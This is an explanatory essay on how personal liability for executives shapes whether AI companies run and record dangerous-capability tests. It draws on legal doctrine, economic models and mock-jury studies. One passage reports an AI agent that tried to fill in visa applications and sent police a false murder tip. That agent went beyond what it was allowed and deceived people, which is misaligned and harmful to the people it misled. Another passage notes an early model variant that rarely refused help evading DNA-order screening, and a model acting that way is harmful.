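# Does personal liability for executives bring internal evidence of danger to light or suppress it?

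## Personal liability and the evidence a company holds about danger

When a product hurts people, the company that made it is usually held liable, rather than the people who run it. Some laws also impose personal executive liability, which means an individual executive can face fines, prison, bans or damages. Legislators have applied it to company accounts, medicines and food, and may extend it to AI. Several US senators want civil and criminal liability for the makers of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

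Much of the value of personal liability laws depends on how they affect internal evidence of danger, meaning the test results, analyses, warnings and records inside a company showing that its product may cause serious harm. Executives largely decide how much of this evidence their company produces, and personal liability may lead them to gather more of it or less.

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company has a model nearly ready for release. Her head of biosecurity wants money for a test that may show that the model can help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Should she pay for it?

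The test is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which checks whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm. Cheap versions are sets of exam questions. In one, described in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the independent evaluator SecureBio gave virology questions to an OpenAI model in the weeks before its release. The model got about 61% right, compared with an expert baseline of about 22%. Testing whether a model can help someone grow a virus takes a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks and 39 four-hour lab sessions to work through tasks that simulate building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had only the internet, and the rest also had the best AI models of the time. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks, compared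 with five of the 76 without it.

That seemingly reassuring result is out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks and found that the 2025 models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a new trial could find that they help novices more. But an eight-week trial would take more than twice as long as the 22 days between SecureBio's first access to the OpenAI model and the model's public release.

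Test results can also hurt an executive more than they help. Current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges, so a clean result would not prove the executive's model safe, while a bad result would leave a dated record in the company's files. But testing lets a company find gaps and fix them. When OpenAI switched off its separate biological filters for testing, SecureBio found that an early variant of the model refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused all of them.

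### Two answers

Giorgos Tsetis (2026), who co-founded the supplement company Nutrafol and now invests in AI companies, argues that personal liability brings danger to light. An AI executive can make billions from a release and risks nothing personally if it goes wrong, he says, while a fine on the company is just another expense. Personal liability would make her worry about dangers that her testing checklist leaves out. It would also give her a reason to make sure she hears about problems early, before her managers play them down. On this view, the chief executive in the example pays for the trial because she would be personally liable for the disaster it might prevent. Tsetis's evidence is his own experience of running one company. Because the rule would burden companies he invests in, his argument is harder to dismiss as self-interested.

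The same fear of liability could also lead an executive to suppress evidence. If the law punishes her for releasing a model she knew to be dangerous, testing the model may give a prosecutor proof that would otherwise not exist. Once she knows the result, a jury that has read it will see all her later choices differently, including a sensible decision to release the model with extra safeguards. So she consults her lawyer before her scientists. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, describes this pattern among companies and their insurers. Lawyers can look like a better investment than safety engineers, and organisations bury investigators' findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The paper reports evidence of this from cyber insurance.

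That evidence, like most of the best-documented suppression, concerns the liability of organisations and may not apply to the personal liability of executives. An executive can't budget for prison the way a company can budget for damages, so personal liability might lead executives to avoid evidence of danger more than company liability does, or to search for it much more.

### Who normally pays

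A company is a legal person, separate from its owners and managers, and can itself owe damages. Petrin (2026) explains in *AI Accountability from the Outside In* that because a company cannot act without people, courts traditionally attribute a person's wrong to the company. They may treat the acts of senior people as the company's own, and may also hold the company liable for the wrongs of ordinary employees, which lawyers call vicarious liability. In a companion summary, Petrin writes that courts in AI cases so far have treated the harm as the responsibility of the companies that build and deploy the systems. Fontenot, Broder and colleagues (2026) write in *Corporate Governance 2026* that US officers and directors are normally liable for their company's violations only if they took part directly or completely neglected supervision.

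Executives who are sued by name seldom pay out of their own pockets. Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, lets a company cover an executive's costs in civil, criminal and administrative cases under the Delaware Code's *Indemnification of officers, directors, employees and agents; insurance* (2023). The company can also pay her legal bills as they arrive, and she generally has to repay the money only if a court finally rules that she was not entitled to it, according to Financier Worldwide's *Director & officer indemnification and advancement provisions under Delaware law* (2021). When shareholders sue on the company's behalf, the company has no power to pay the judgment, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 145*. Directors' and officers' insurance, which the company buys for its leaders, can cover much of what the company does not.

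Delaware allows this protection only if the executive acted in good faith and, in a criminal case, had no reasonable cause to believe that her conduct was unlawful. A bad test result could make both harder to show. Because of the test, the chief executive may therefore lose the company's help in paying for her liability, as well as being more likely to be found liable.

Outside directors, the board members who do not work for the company as managers, rarely pay legal claims with their own money. *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) reports thirteen cases in 25 years in the US. The best known followed the collapses of WorldCom, where twelve outside directors paid $24.75 million, and Enron, where ten paid $13 million and a further $1.5 million in a suit over employee benefits. Such payments require an unusual combination of events, above all that the company is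 insolvent and the damages exceed its insurance. A chief executive is more involved in decisions than an outside director, so her risk of paying is probably higher, and insurance cannot protect her from prison.

The same study found that many board members believed the risk to be far higher than it was. People act on the risk they perceive, so even a law under which executives almost never pay out of their own pockets could frighten them into testing for danger or into avoiding tests.

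### Knowing, signing and holding the position

Three things can trigger personal liability: what the executive knew, what she signed, and what position she held.

Knowledge-based liability requires proof that the executive knew about the danger or knew that a statement was false. For example, if the head of a car company reads a report that the brakes fail, sells the cars anyway and tells the regulator that the brakes are sound, the prosecutor has to prove that he knew the brakes were faulty.

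A certification rule requires a named executive to sign a statement about the company's accounts, controls or safety and to answer for its truth. The best-known is the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the standard example is a chief executive who signs accounts that hide a large loss. A certification rule may still reserve its harshest penalties for people who knew the statement was false.

Position-based liability holds executives responsible for violations they had the authority to prevent, whether or not they knew about them. For example, a food company's president may be guilty if its warehouse ships contaminated food, even if nobody told her about the contamination. The US responsible corporate officer doctrine allows such convictions for certain public-health violations. This is close to strict liability. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*,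 gives the example of a tiger's owner, who is liable if the tiger hurts anyone, whatever precautions the owner took.

The chief executive with the unfinished model has quite different incentives under each of these rules. If liability depends on knowledge, running the trial may create the missing proof that she knew of the danger. If it depends on her position, ignorance doesn't protect her, and the trial gives her a chance to prevent the harm. If she has to sign a statement, her incentive depends on its wording. "We know of no serious danger" is easier to sign if she hasn't run the trial, but she would have to run it before she could sign "We tested for this danger, and here is what we found."

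Supporters of liability sometimes fail to distinguish liability based on an executive's position from liability based on what the executive knew. Tsetis recalls an industry in which the people in charge answered for the safety of what they sold, which sounds like position-based liability. For AI, he mainly proposes penalties for leaders who know of serious risks and release anyway, ignore warnings or hide problems. He would also penalize leaders who underfund their safety teams, which would cover some deliberate ignorance. But a knowledge-based rule may not produce the good habits that he credits to the supplement rules. Petrin points to another weakness of knowledge-based rules. An AI system may cause harm that no one intended or knew about, in which case there may be no guilty state of mind to find.

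### Wilful blindness

Courts can partly address the problem of executives who prefer not to know, because they may treat wilful blindness as knowledge. Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact that one believes is probably true. The US Supreme Court set out the requirements in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), which FindLaw reproduces. In that case, Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer that wanted to make a deep fryer for the US market, bought a French competitor's fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patent problems without telling him about the copying, and he found none.

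The Court held Pentalpha liable. Under its test, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Recklessness (being aware of a substantial risk) and negligence (failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed) are not enough. The Court also rejected a lower court's looser standard, "deliberate indifference" to a known risk, partly because it required no active effort to stay ignorant.

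Suppose the chief executive thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the model can help a novice, and she turns down the trial because it costs too much and would delay the launch. That is probably not wilful blindness, because one in five is hardly a high probability and not buying a test looks more like inaction than like Pentalpha's scheme. She could also cite the 2025 lab trial as a reason for doubt. Her position is much worse if her head of biosecurity has written that the model almost certainly can help a novice, and she then cancels the trial that would confirm it. So the doctrine applies to executives who already suspect the answer when they stop looking, but it is much less effective against those who arrange matters so that they never form a suspicion.

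### What the other side can find out

A test result puts an executive at legal risk only if someone outside the company can get it. In a US lawsuit, outsiders usually get it through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. The main barrier is attorney-client privilege, which lets a company withhold confidential communications made to get legal advice.

The leading decision on how privilege works for companies is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Accountants had discovered that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug company, had made payments to foreign officials. Upjohn's chief lawyer sent managers a questionnaire and interviewed staff, and the company reported some of the payments to the authorities. The tax service then demanded the questionnaires and the interview notes. The Court refused the demand, but it held that privilege covers only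 communications with a lawyer and not the underlying facts, a distinction that matters a great deal for safety testing. An employee can refuse to reveal what she told the lawyer, but she can't refuse to reveal what she saw merely because she also told the lawyer about it. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes a September 2025 decision in which a federal court in Colorado applied the same distinction, allowing the plaintiff to question witnesses about the facts but denying her the notes of the lawyer who had investigated her complaint.

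If ten volunteers in the chief executive's trial produce the test virus, their success is a fact, and a court can make the scientist who watched them testify to it. The lawyer's memo on what the result means for the launch stays private. But somebody has to know whom to ask. A victim's family that has never heard of the trial has no list of employees to question, whereas the tax service had one from Upjohn and had already interviewed about 25 of the people on it.

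The courts in *Upjohn* disagreed about whether legal privilege helps or hinders companies in uncovering unpleasant facts. The appeals court feared that broad privilege would encourage senior managers to ignore such facts and create a "zone of silence". The Supreme Court thought that companies would investigate less deeply and less well without privilege. Its opinion supports that prediction with reasoning and earlier cases but offers no data.

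### Three forms of suppression, and why they are hard to count

An executive who wants less evidence against her can run fewer tests, run them through lawyers, or keep mildly worded records or none. The chief executive could drop the lab trial, or shrink it to a few volunteers with no laboratory. She could have a law firm hire the lab and receive the results, hoping that privilege will cover the report. Or she could run the trial openly but hint that the report should mention "areas for further work" and that anything worse should be passed on by telephone. In a 1947 passage that *Upjohn* quotes, the Supreme Court warned that if opponents could demand lawyers' files, "much of what is now put down in writing would remain unwritten". Scientists have the same incentive to write less down.

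Having a lawyer commission the trial does less damage than not running it, because someone in the company still learns the result and can fix the model. Soft wording may mislead the company's own board as well as its opponents.

The most harmful form is also the hardest to detect, because a test that was never run leaves no trace. In October 2026, Kahn reports, Anthropic disclosed that one of its AI agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent police a false tip about a murder. The company had apparently learned of this only recently, months afterwards, while searching old logs. It could do so because the logs existed, whereas an abandoned lab trial leaves none to search.

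Companies may also test too little for reasons unrelated to personal liability. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small trial of how much an unreleased model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus, with no lab work. It concludes that the model offers no material help, but acknowledges that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, so the evidence for that firm conclusion is weak. Fear of lawsuits could lead a company to run such a limited trial, but so could a tight budget or a new testing programme, and Reflection was already starting lab trials for more capable models. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) blames commercial pressure, arguing that developers design their tests to confirm that a model is ready for launch. That pressure would exist even if executives faced no personal liability.

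A count of tests or warnings is therefore weak evidence of how liability affects disclosure. If recorded warnings rise after a new law, the products may have become more dangerous, or staff may be looking harder for danger or writing more frankly. The known cases of suppression are also a skewed sample. They come mostly from companies that wrote something down and later lost control of their files, so the companies that suppressed evidence most successfully are the least likely to appear.

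## What economic theory predicts about testing and looking away

Nobody can count the tests that companies never ran, but economists can work out when a self-interested decision-maker would skip one. Most of their models concern companies and compare what a company pays if it stays ignorant with what it pays if it learns the truth. The result depends heavily on how the law treats the company's knowledge.

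### When a company pays to learn

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, considered a company that does not know whether its activity is risky but can find out at a fixed cost, for example by running more laboratory tests. Under strict liability, the company pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Goeschl and Pfrommer (2015), in *Learning by Negligence*, report Shavell's finding that strict liability gives the company the right incentive both to test and to take care, while only some versions of the negligence rule do.

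Suppose a product has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, it will do $200 million of harm unless the company adds a $50 million safeguard. A test that costs $3 million reveals whether the product is dangerous.

Under strict liability, a company that neither tests nor buys the safeguard expects to pay $20 million in damages. Buying the safeguard without testing would cost more than that. Testing costs $3 million and leaves a 10% chance of needing the safeguard, for an average total of $8 million, so the company tests. This is also the best choice for society, because a strictly liable company bears all the costs of its choice, including the harm to other people.

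Under negligence, a company's incentive to test depends on what the court expects it to know. The court may ask only whether the company took reasonable care given what it actually knew, which Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) call the "actual information" rule in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. This rule is the closest thing in these models to knowledge-based liability for executives. Under it, a company that never tested is not negligent if it declines to spend $50 million to prevent an expected $20 million of harm, so it pays nothing. Testing would cost it $8 million, so it stays ignorant.

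Shavell found that a negligence rule gives companies the right incentive to test if courts can treat ignorance as a failure of care. If a company is liable whenever it skipped a test that was worth running, it again faces $20 million for not testing and $8 million for testing. Courts can get the same effect by requiring the care that a company would have taken after testing sensibly. But if they always require the care appropriate to the product's true danger, a company that tests and then meets the standard escapes liability for any remaining harm, so it may pay for tests that cost more than they are worth.

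These results assume that the company cares only about its average costs and has no insurance. Bajtelsmit and Thistle dropped both assumptions and found that even strict liability can then fail to make companies test. A company that hasn't tested its product can buy insurance at an average price. If it tests, it may learn that the product is dangerous and that its insurance and precautions will cost much more, so a company that wants to avoid that financial risk may prefer not to test. Insurers could fix this by charging everyone the same premium and giving a rebate to companies that discover a danger and pay for the extra care.

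Shavell also assumed that testing gives a definitive answer. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) cites later work by Friehe and Schulte showing that inefficiencies appear when companies may not get definitive evidence. This seriously limits how far Shavell's result applies to AI tests.

### Why a duty to disclose can reduce testing

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, showed that requiring companies to disclose what they know about their products' risks can discourage them from investigating those risks.

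The companies in the model start out not knowing how harmful their products are. Suppose first that they owe nothing for the harm and can choose what to disclose. A company that tests its product will announce a good result, which raises its earnings, and keep quiet about a bad one. Buyers are somewhat suspicious of silence, but they can't tell whether a silent company is hiding a bad result or never ran the test. A company that hides a bad result therefore earns the same as if it had never tested, less the price of the test.

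Now suppose the law requires companies to disclose whatever they find. Testing becomes less attractive because a bad result now cuts sales. Not testing also becomes more attractive, because buyers know that a company would have had to disclose a bad result and no longer suspect a silent company of hiding one. For both reasons, fewer companies test.

Polinsky and Shavell found that mandatory disclosure can leave the public better or worse off, because the public sees every result but companies produce fewer of them. They could not find a simple condition that separates the two cases. They expect companies to test too little under mandatory disclosure, because buyers get part of the benefit of the information. In their model, when demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the information is worth half as much to the company as to society.

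A negligence rule doesn't change these conclusions. Companies take the care the law requires, so they don't have to pay, and buyers still bear the remaining harm. Under strict liability, however, buyers expect full compensation for any harm, so they don't care how dangerous the product is. A bad test result no longer drives them away, and the company loses nothing by disclosing it. The company still has a reason to test, because it will pay for the harm and wants to set its price accordingly.

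This depends on the company being able to pay. If damages could exceed everything it owns, buyers would have to worry about the danger again, and a duty to disclose could discourage testing. It also depends on buyers being the people at risk. If an AI model helped someone start an epidemic, most of the victims would not be the company's customers. The company may then worry less about how buyers react to a bad test result than about how the government reacts.

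Figueroa and colleagues modeled whether a company will investigate the harm its product may cause. In their model, a regulator can fine a company only with proof of harm. If the expected harm is small, the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, so investigating can only expose the company to a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans such products. The company could investigate to escape the ban, but the fines that lead the regulator to make efficient decisions would then take all the company's profit, so it doesn't investigate in this case either. To get companies to investigate, lawmakers would have to accept some worse decisions by the regulator, for example by letting it ban products without proof even when the expected harm is small, or by capping fines when the expected harm is large.

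Investigation in this model also takes resources the company could have used to finish its product. When companies race for the same market, each therefore investigates less than a monopolist would, although total investigation may still rise because more companies are doing it.

### When monitoring exposes the company

A company can also hurt itself by looking for wrongdoing by its own staff. In the US, a company is vicariously liable for crimes that employees commit in the course of their jobs, even when they disobey explicit instructions. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, pointed out that monitoring employees deters some crimes but makes the authorities more likely to learn about the rest.

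Suppose ten employees break the law when nobody monitors them, and prosecutors catch one, so the company pays one fine. With monitoring, only six employees break the law, but the company's own files help prosecutors catch two of them, so the company pays two fines even though there are fewer crimes. Larger fines further discourage monitoring, because a company that monitors pays any increase twice instead of once. A government that responds to too little monitoring by raising penalties may therefore get even less of it.

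Safety tests have the same two effects, since they lead to fixes and leave records.

In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) favour a penalty that is high by default and much lower, but never zero, for companies that monitor, investigate and report. This combines strict liability with a rule under which companies pay only if they failed to monitor. Strict liability alone is good at making companies consider the full cost of their activities, but it can penalise them for detecting and reporting wrongdoing. The second rule alone would encourage monitoring, but a company that monitored properly could then ignore the harm its business still caused.

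The lower penalty equals the harm divided by the probability that the authorities detect the crime. For example, if a crime does $10 million of harm and the authorities detect one in four such crimes, the company pays $40 million for each one they detect. On average the company still pays $10 million per crime, the full harm, even though it did everything the law required.

The size of the discount matters because a company has to investigate and report after the wrongdoing, when keeping quiet is most tempting. US federal sentencing guidelines reduced fines for companies that carried out certain compliance duties, and at least 18 states gave companies some legal privilege for their environmental audits. Arlen and Kraakman concluded that neither approach gave companies enough incentive to monitor, investigate and report.

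### From companies to executives

In all these models the company decides whether to look. Personal liability gives the executive who really decides interests that differ from the company's.

Polinsky and Shavell find that a duty to disclose no longer discourages testing if the company is strictly liable, because buyers who will be compensated for harm have no reason to react to bad news. This result doesn't carry over to personal liability, because imprisoning an executive doesn't compensate buyers. Even if she is liable regardless of what she knew, buyers still bear the harm unless the company is strictly liable too. They will therefore still react to bad news, and she will still have a commercial reason not to look for it.

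Shavell's result applies only partly to executives. Strict liability gives companies the right incentive because they pay an amount equal to the harm they do. An executive can't pay for the harm of an epidemic, and a prison sentence can't grow in proportion to the number of victims. A penalty that doesn't depend on what she knew may still give her a reason to test, but it won't necessarily lead her to run the right number of tests.

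The company pays for most of the tests, while the executive bears the personal penalty, so she might spend too much of its money on protecting herself. But she may also lose a bonus or her job if testing delays a launch. The company can raise her salary to make up for the legal risk, and Arlen and Kraakman expect companies to do this for harm that employees cause unintentionally. A higher salary doesn't remove her reason to reduce the risk, because she keeps the salary whatever she does about testing.

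Bajtelsmit and Thistle found that without insurance, strict liability always gives cautious people a reason to learn about risk, at least when learning is free. They explicitly exclude non-monetary penalties from their analysis, so this is only a hint that the threat of prison, which can't be insured against, would encourage testing more than the threat of damages does.

The interests of company and executive conflict most over reporting. Arlen and Kraakman want companies to report wrongdoing partly because it ensures that the government prosecutes the people responsible. If the chief executive is one of those people, a report that reduces the company's penalty also leads to her own prosecution, and she may be the one who decides whether to make it.

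### A worked example

The chief executive with the unfinished model could lose money, her career or her freedom, and we can measure all her possible losses in the same arbitrary units. The model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If she releases a dangerous model without fixing it, there is a 20% chance that it causes harm that investigators trace to her. Fixing it first lowers that chance to 5%. She loses 0.1 units by testing the model, and the test always gives the right answer. She loses 5 units by fixing it, so she won't do so unless she knows it needs fixing.

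Suppose the law penalises her 100 if she knew of the danger and 10 if she didn't. If she doesn't test, her expected loss is 10% × 20% × 10, or 0.2. If she tests, she pays 0.1 and has a 10% chance of finding a danger. She then pays 5 for the fix and faces a 5% chance of the penalty of 100, an expected loss of another 5. Her total expected loss is 0.1 + 10% × (5 + 5), or 1.1, so she doesn't test.

Now suppose the penalty is 100 whether or not she knew. Not testing costs her 10% × 20% × 100, or 2.0. Testing and fixing still costs 1.1, so she tests.

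Her written records can reverse this. Suppose the test report makes it easier to trace any later harm to her, so that the chance after a fix is 15% instead of 5%. Testing and fixing now costs 0.1 + 10% × (5 + 15), or 2.1, slightly more than the 2.0 for not testing, so she goes back to not testing. This is Arlen's problem applied to one person, because the test makes harm less likely but any remaining harm easier to prove against her.

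Lawmakers might try to encourage testing by lowering the penalty for executives who test. Suppose the penalties are again 100 for knowing and 10 for not knowing, but the 100 falls to 30 for anyone who ran the test, even if she then fixed nothing. An executive who finds a danger would release the model unfixed, because that costs her 20% × 30, or 6, while fixing it costs 5 + 5% × 30, or 6.5. But she still wouldn't test in the first place, because testing costs 0.7 in total and not testing costs 0.2.

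A better version gives the discount only to executives who fix what they find, and adds an expected penalty of 1 for skipping a required test. The expected cost of not testing is then 0.2 + 1, or 1.2, while the expected cost of testing and fixing is 0.1 + 10% × 6.5, or 0.75. The executive therefore tests, and fixes any danger she finds.

| Rule | Don't test | Test, and fix any danger | Test, and release anyway | Her best choice |
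|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 if she knew, 10 if not | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 | Don't test |
| 100 either way | 2.0 | 1.1 | 2.1 | Test and fix |
| 100 either way, and records make harm easier to trace | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 or more | Don't test |
| 30 for anyone who tested, 10 if she didn't know | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.7 | Don't test |
| 30 only if she fixed the danger, plus 1 for skipping the test | 1.2 | 0.75 | 2.1 | Test and fix |

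The ratio of the penalty for knowing to the penalty for not knowing matters more here than how severe they are. Suppose a legislature multiplies both penalties by ten, to 1,000 for knowing and 100 for not knowing. Not testing now costs her 2.0, but testing and fixing costs 5.6, so she has an even stronger reason not to test. The fix cuts her chance of being caught up in a disaster to a quarter, but knowing about the danger makes her penalty ten times larger. As long as knowing multiplies the penalty by four or more, raising both penalties in proportion will never persuade her to test.

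Narrowing the gap between the two penalties can lead her to test. If the penalty for knowing stays at 100, she starts testing once the penalty for not knowing rises above 55. Lawmakers can't close the gap by making both penalties lenient, though, because a single penalty has to exceed 40 before she tests. If both penalties were 10, not testing would cost her 0.2, while even testing and then doing nothing would cost 0.3.

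Under the last rule in the table, the executive tests mainly because of the penalty for skipping the test. Without the discount she would still test, but only narrowly, with an expected loss of 1.1 if she tests and 1.2 if she doesn't. Without the penalty for skipping, she wouldn't test at all. A regulator could impose that penalty every time someone skips a test, or it could wait until harm occurs and add 50 to the penalty of an executive who hadn't tested, which adds the same expected penalty (10% × 20% × 50 = 1). Poggi and Strulovici (2020), in *Liability Design with Information Acquisition*, support the second approach for companies that can't pay for all the damage they might do. They show that any liability scheme in their model can be replaced by one whose penalties depend only on the evidence the company had gathered when the damage occurred.

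A regulator who knows less than the company may specify a required test badly. Polinsky and Shavell mention that US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. A product could pass such a test while the executive remains unaware of an important danger that the test doesn't cover.

### How far to trust the arithmetic

The example assumes that the chief executive knows all the probabilities and minimises her expected loss. Real executives do neither, and experiments show that some people prefer not to know even when no court is involved.

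Mistaken beliefs about the probabilities can make even a good rule fail. Suppose the penalty is 100 either way, and the executive thinks investigators are only a quarter as likely to trace harm to her as they really are. Not testing then seems to cost her 0.5 and testing at least 0.6, so she doesn't test. Executives who overestimate the risk, as many board members do according to Black and colleagues, would be easier to persuade to test under this rule. Under the original rule, overestimating the risk doesn't encourage testing, for the same reason that raising both penalties doesn't.

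Her choice also depends on how strongly she already suspects a danger. Suppose she thinks it is 60% likely instead of 10%. Under the original rule she still prefers not to test, because her expected loss is 1.2 if she doesn't test and 6.1 if she does. But a belief that strong might let a court treat her refusal to test as wilful blindness and punish her as if she had known. If she is sure that it would, her expected loss from not testing rises to 12, so she tests.

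Assuming a perfect test matters less. If the test caught only half of all dangers, testing under the equal-penalty rule would cost her 1.6, which is still less than 2.0. It's a bigger problem if no test before release can find the danger. Goeschl and Pfrommer argue that people learn about many new technologies only by using them. Strict liability may then deter the use that would have revealed the risk, and they find that a well-designed negligence rule can do better.

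The arithmetic shows which way a law pushes an executive, but it can't predict what she will do, because conscience could easily outweigh the penalties. Under the original rule, testing leaves her 0.9 units worse off than ignorance does. If she would give up more than 9 units to avoid releasing a dangerous model, a 10% chance of preventing that is worth more than 0.9 to her, and she tests. Nine units is less than a tenth of the penalty for knowing. Concern for her reputation might also lead her to test, although it could instead make her fear a bad result that becomes public.

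Whistleblowers can reveal a bad test result or a refusal to test. In *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, Lee studied sellers who are strictly liable for harm that nobody could have known about before some customers suffered it. These sellers have a reason to test too little, because they fear a whistleblower will leak a bad result. They also have a reason to test too much in secret, so that they can drop or fix a harmful product before the public finds out.

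Refusing to pay for the test becomes riskier for the chief executive if her head of biosecurity might tell a court that she refused. Suppose the court would then punish her as though she had known of the danger. Under the original rule, she would test only if she thought the chance of such testimony was above 50%. Whistleblowing would make her less willing to test if staff were likely to leak bad results but keep quiet about tests that never happened.

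## Experiments on jurors and on people who avoid knowing

In the worked example, the chief executive skipped the test because the law punished her ten times as heavily if she knew of the danger. Jurors can create a similar gap in punishment if they react more angrily to a defendant who knew. Researchers have tested whether mock jurors do this, and whether people avoid unwelcome knowledge when no law gives them a reason to.

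### Jurors and companies that weighed the risk

In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and come on top of compensation, after a fire burned six people in a Chevrolet Malibu. The victims' lawyers relied heavily on a company analysis that valued preventing such fires at no more than $2.40 per car. Moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59. In *Corporate risk analysis* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi asked whether jurors punish a company merely for making such a calculation.

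*Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) reports the results of an experiment in which 489 people eligible for jury service received different versions of a case about a car with a dangerous electrical system. The company could have changed the design for $40 million, or $400 per car, and prevented ten expected deaths, but it didn't. It had since fixed later models, and a court had already awarded $800,000 in compensation. Participants read standard jury instructions and decided whether to add punitive damages, and how much. The paper also reports the results of a sequel with 206 people.

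| What the company had done | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis; it thought any risk was insignificant | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis that valued a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis that valued a life at $3 million, as the safety regulator did | No fewer | $10 million |
| An engineer's analysis that the company never used (sequel) | 89% | $3 million |
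| Analysis, plus an explanation of how similar studies had made its cars safer (sequel) | 76% | $1 million |

Jurors gave the heaviest punishment to the company that put the highest value on its customers' lives. Viscusi suspects that they took the company's $3 million figure as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it to teach the company anything. The median award tripled even when the analysis played no part in the company's decision. Explaining to jurors what such studies are for brought the median back down to $1 million, the same as for a company that had done no analysis.

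In the worked example, raising both penalties was useless when one was four times the other. Among these jurors, the median award rose by a factor of 3.5 or 10. The comparison is loose, because the jurors were judging a company that had left the danger in place, while the executive in the example pays the higher penalty even if she removes it.

It is also unclear whether the jurors were punishing the analysis itself. The company without an analysis believed the risk was insignificant, while the company with one had calculated that about ten people would die and decided that saving them cost too much. Many people would blame the second company more, even if they had no objection to risk analysis. In a reply, *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, the psychologist Robert MacCoun suggests that the results may reflect a conflict between risk analysis and ordinary ideas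 of blame. He doubts Viscusi's explanation, hindsight bias, which is the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was, because every participant knew about the accident and Viscusi offers no evidence that those who read about an analysis thought the accident had been more likely.

None of the versions in the table describes a company that suspected a danger and refused to investigate, or one that investigated and then fixed what it found. An executive deciding whether to test would most want to know how jurors treat those two cases. The study does suggest that she should worry about a memo showing that the company found a danger and decided to accept it.

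Another reason for caution is that the US Supreme Court, in a case about punitive damages against Exxon, declined in a footnote to rely on a body of mock-jury research because Exxon had partly funded it. The footnote, reproduced in the blog post *Exxon-tainted research?*, lists a book that Viscusi co-wrote and that includes this study.

### Jurors and auditors who missed a fraud

Accounting researchers have run similar experiments on auditors, the outside accountants who check a company's books. Auditors get sued when they miss a fraud, which puts them in a position like that of an executive whose model caused a disaster after an evaluation found no dangerous capabilities.

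Reffett (2014), in *The Relative Effects of Identifying Versus Investigating Fraud Risks on Evaluators' Assessments*, describes an earlier experiment of his in which people were more likely to hold auditors liable for missing a fraud if the auditors had identified it as a risk and investigated it than if they had done neither. In the 2014 study, he tested the two steps separately and found that each can make auditors look more negligent.

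More thorough work can also raise the standard that jurors apply. Maksymov and Nelson (2017), in *Malleable Standards of Care Required by Jurors When Assessing Auditor Negligence*, varied how large a sample the auditors had tested. Jurors based their idea of how much testing a careful auditor would do partly on how much these auditors had done, so they held auditors who tested more to a higher standard. That cancels some of the credit those auditors would otherwise get, but some may remain. Brazel, Gimbar and Schaefer (2021), in *The Case of Undetected Fraud*, report some evidence that jurors favour more sceptical auditors, even when those auditors missed the fraud.

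### What changes when the defendant gives a warning

The defendants so far kept what they knew to themselves. Alderman, in *A plea for transparency*, tested what happens when a defendant discloses it. In the case she used, a company collapsed after a fraud and shareholders sued its auditor. The auditor had found a flaw in the company's financial controls but had judged it less serious than a material weakness, which is a flaw that could let a large accounting error go uncaught. Auditors don't have to tell shareholders about lesser flaws, but in half the versions of the case this auditor did.

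The warning helped the auditor most when it was specific. The fraud involved inflated inventory counts. When the auditor had warned that the company tracked its inventory badly, 92% of participants found the auditor not liable, and they awarded no punitive damages. In the other three versions, where the auditor had warned only about management's attitude to controls or hadn't warned at all, between 35% and 65% found it not liable.

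The evidence is thin, however. Alderman invited 1,438 people and got 93 usable responses, or about 23 per version. Across both kinds of flaw, the effect of warnings on verdicts and damages was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Other experiments on warnings have had conflicting results. *Do Audit Data Analytics Influence Juror Perceptions of Audit Quality* (2023) reports that jurors blame auditors less, and the investors suing them more, if the auditors had publicly declared the company's controls inadequate. But a dissertation, *Effects of the concept release on the auditor's reporting model*, found that a paragraph in the audit report drawing attention to a matter made jurors more likely to find against the auditor, even when it discussed the account that later proved wrong.

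Despite these conflicts, the contrast with Viscusi's study is informative. The auditor in Alderman's study knew about the flaw in every version, and only the shareholders' knowledge varied. If jurors punished knowledge alone, her warnings should have made no difference. They may instead object to a defendant who knows of a danger and doesn't warn the people exposed to it. Alderman's shareholders could have sold their shares, but Viscusi's drivers had no chance to buy another car.

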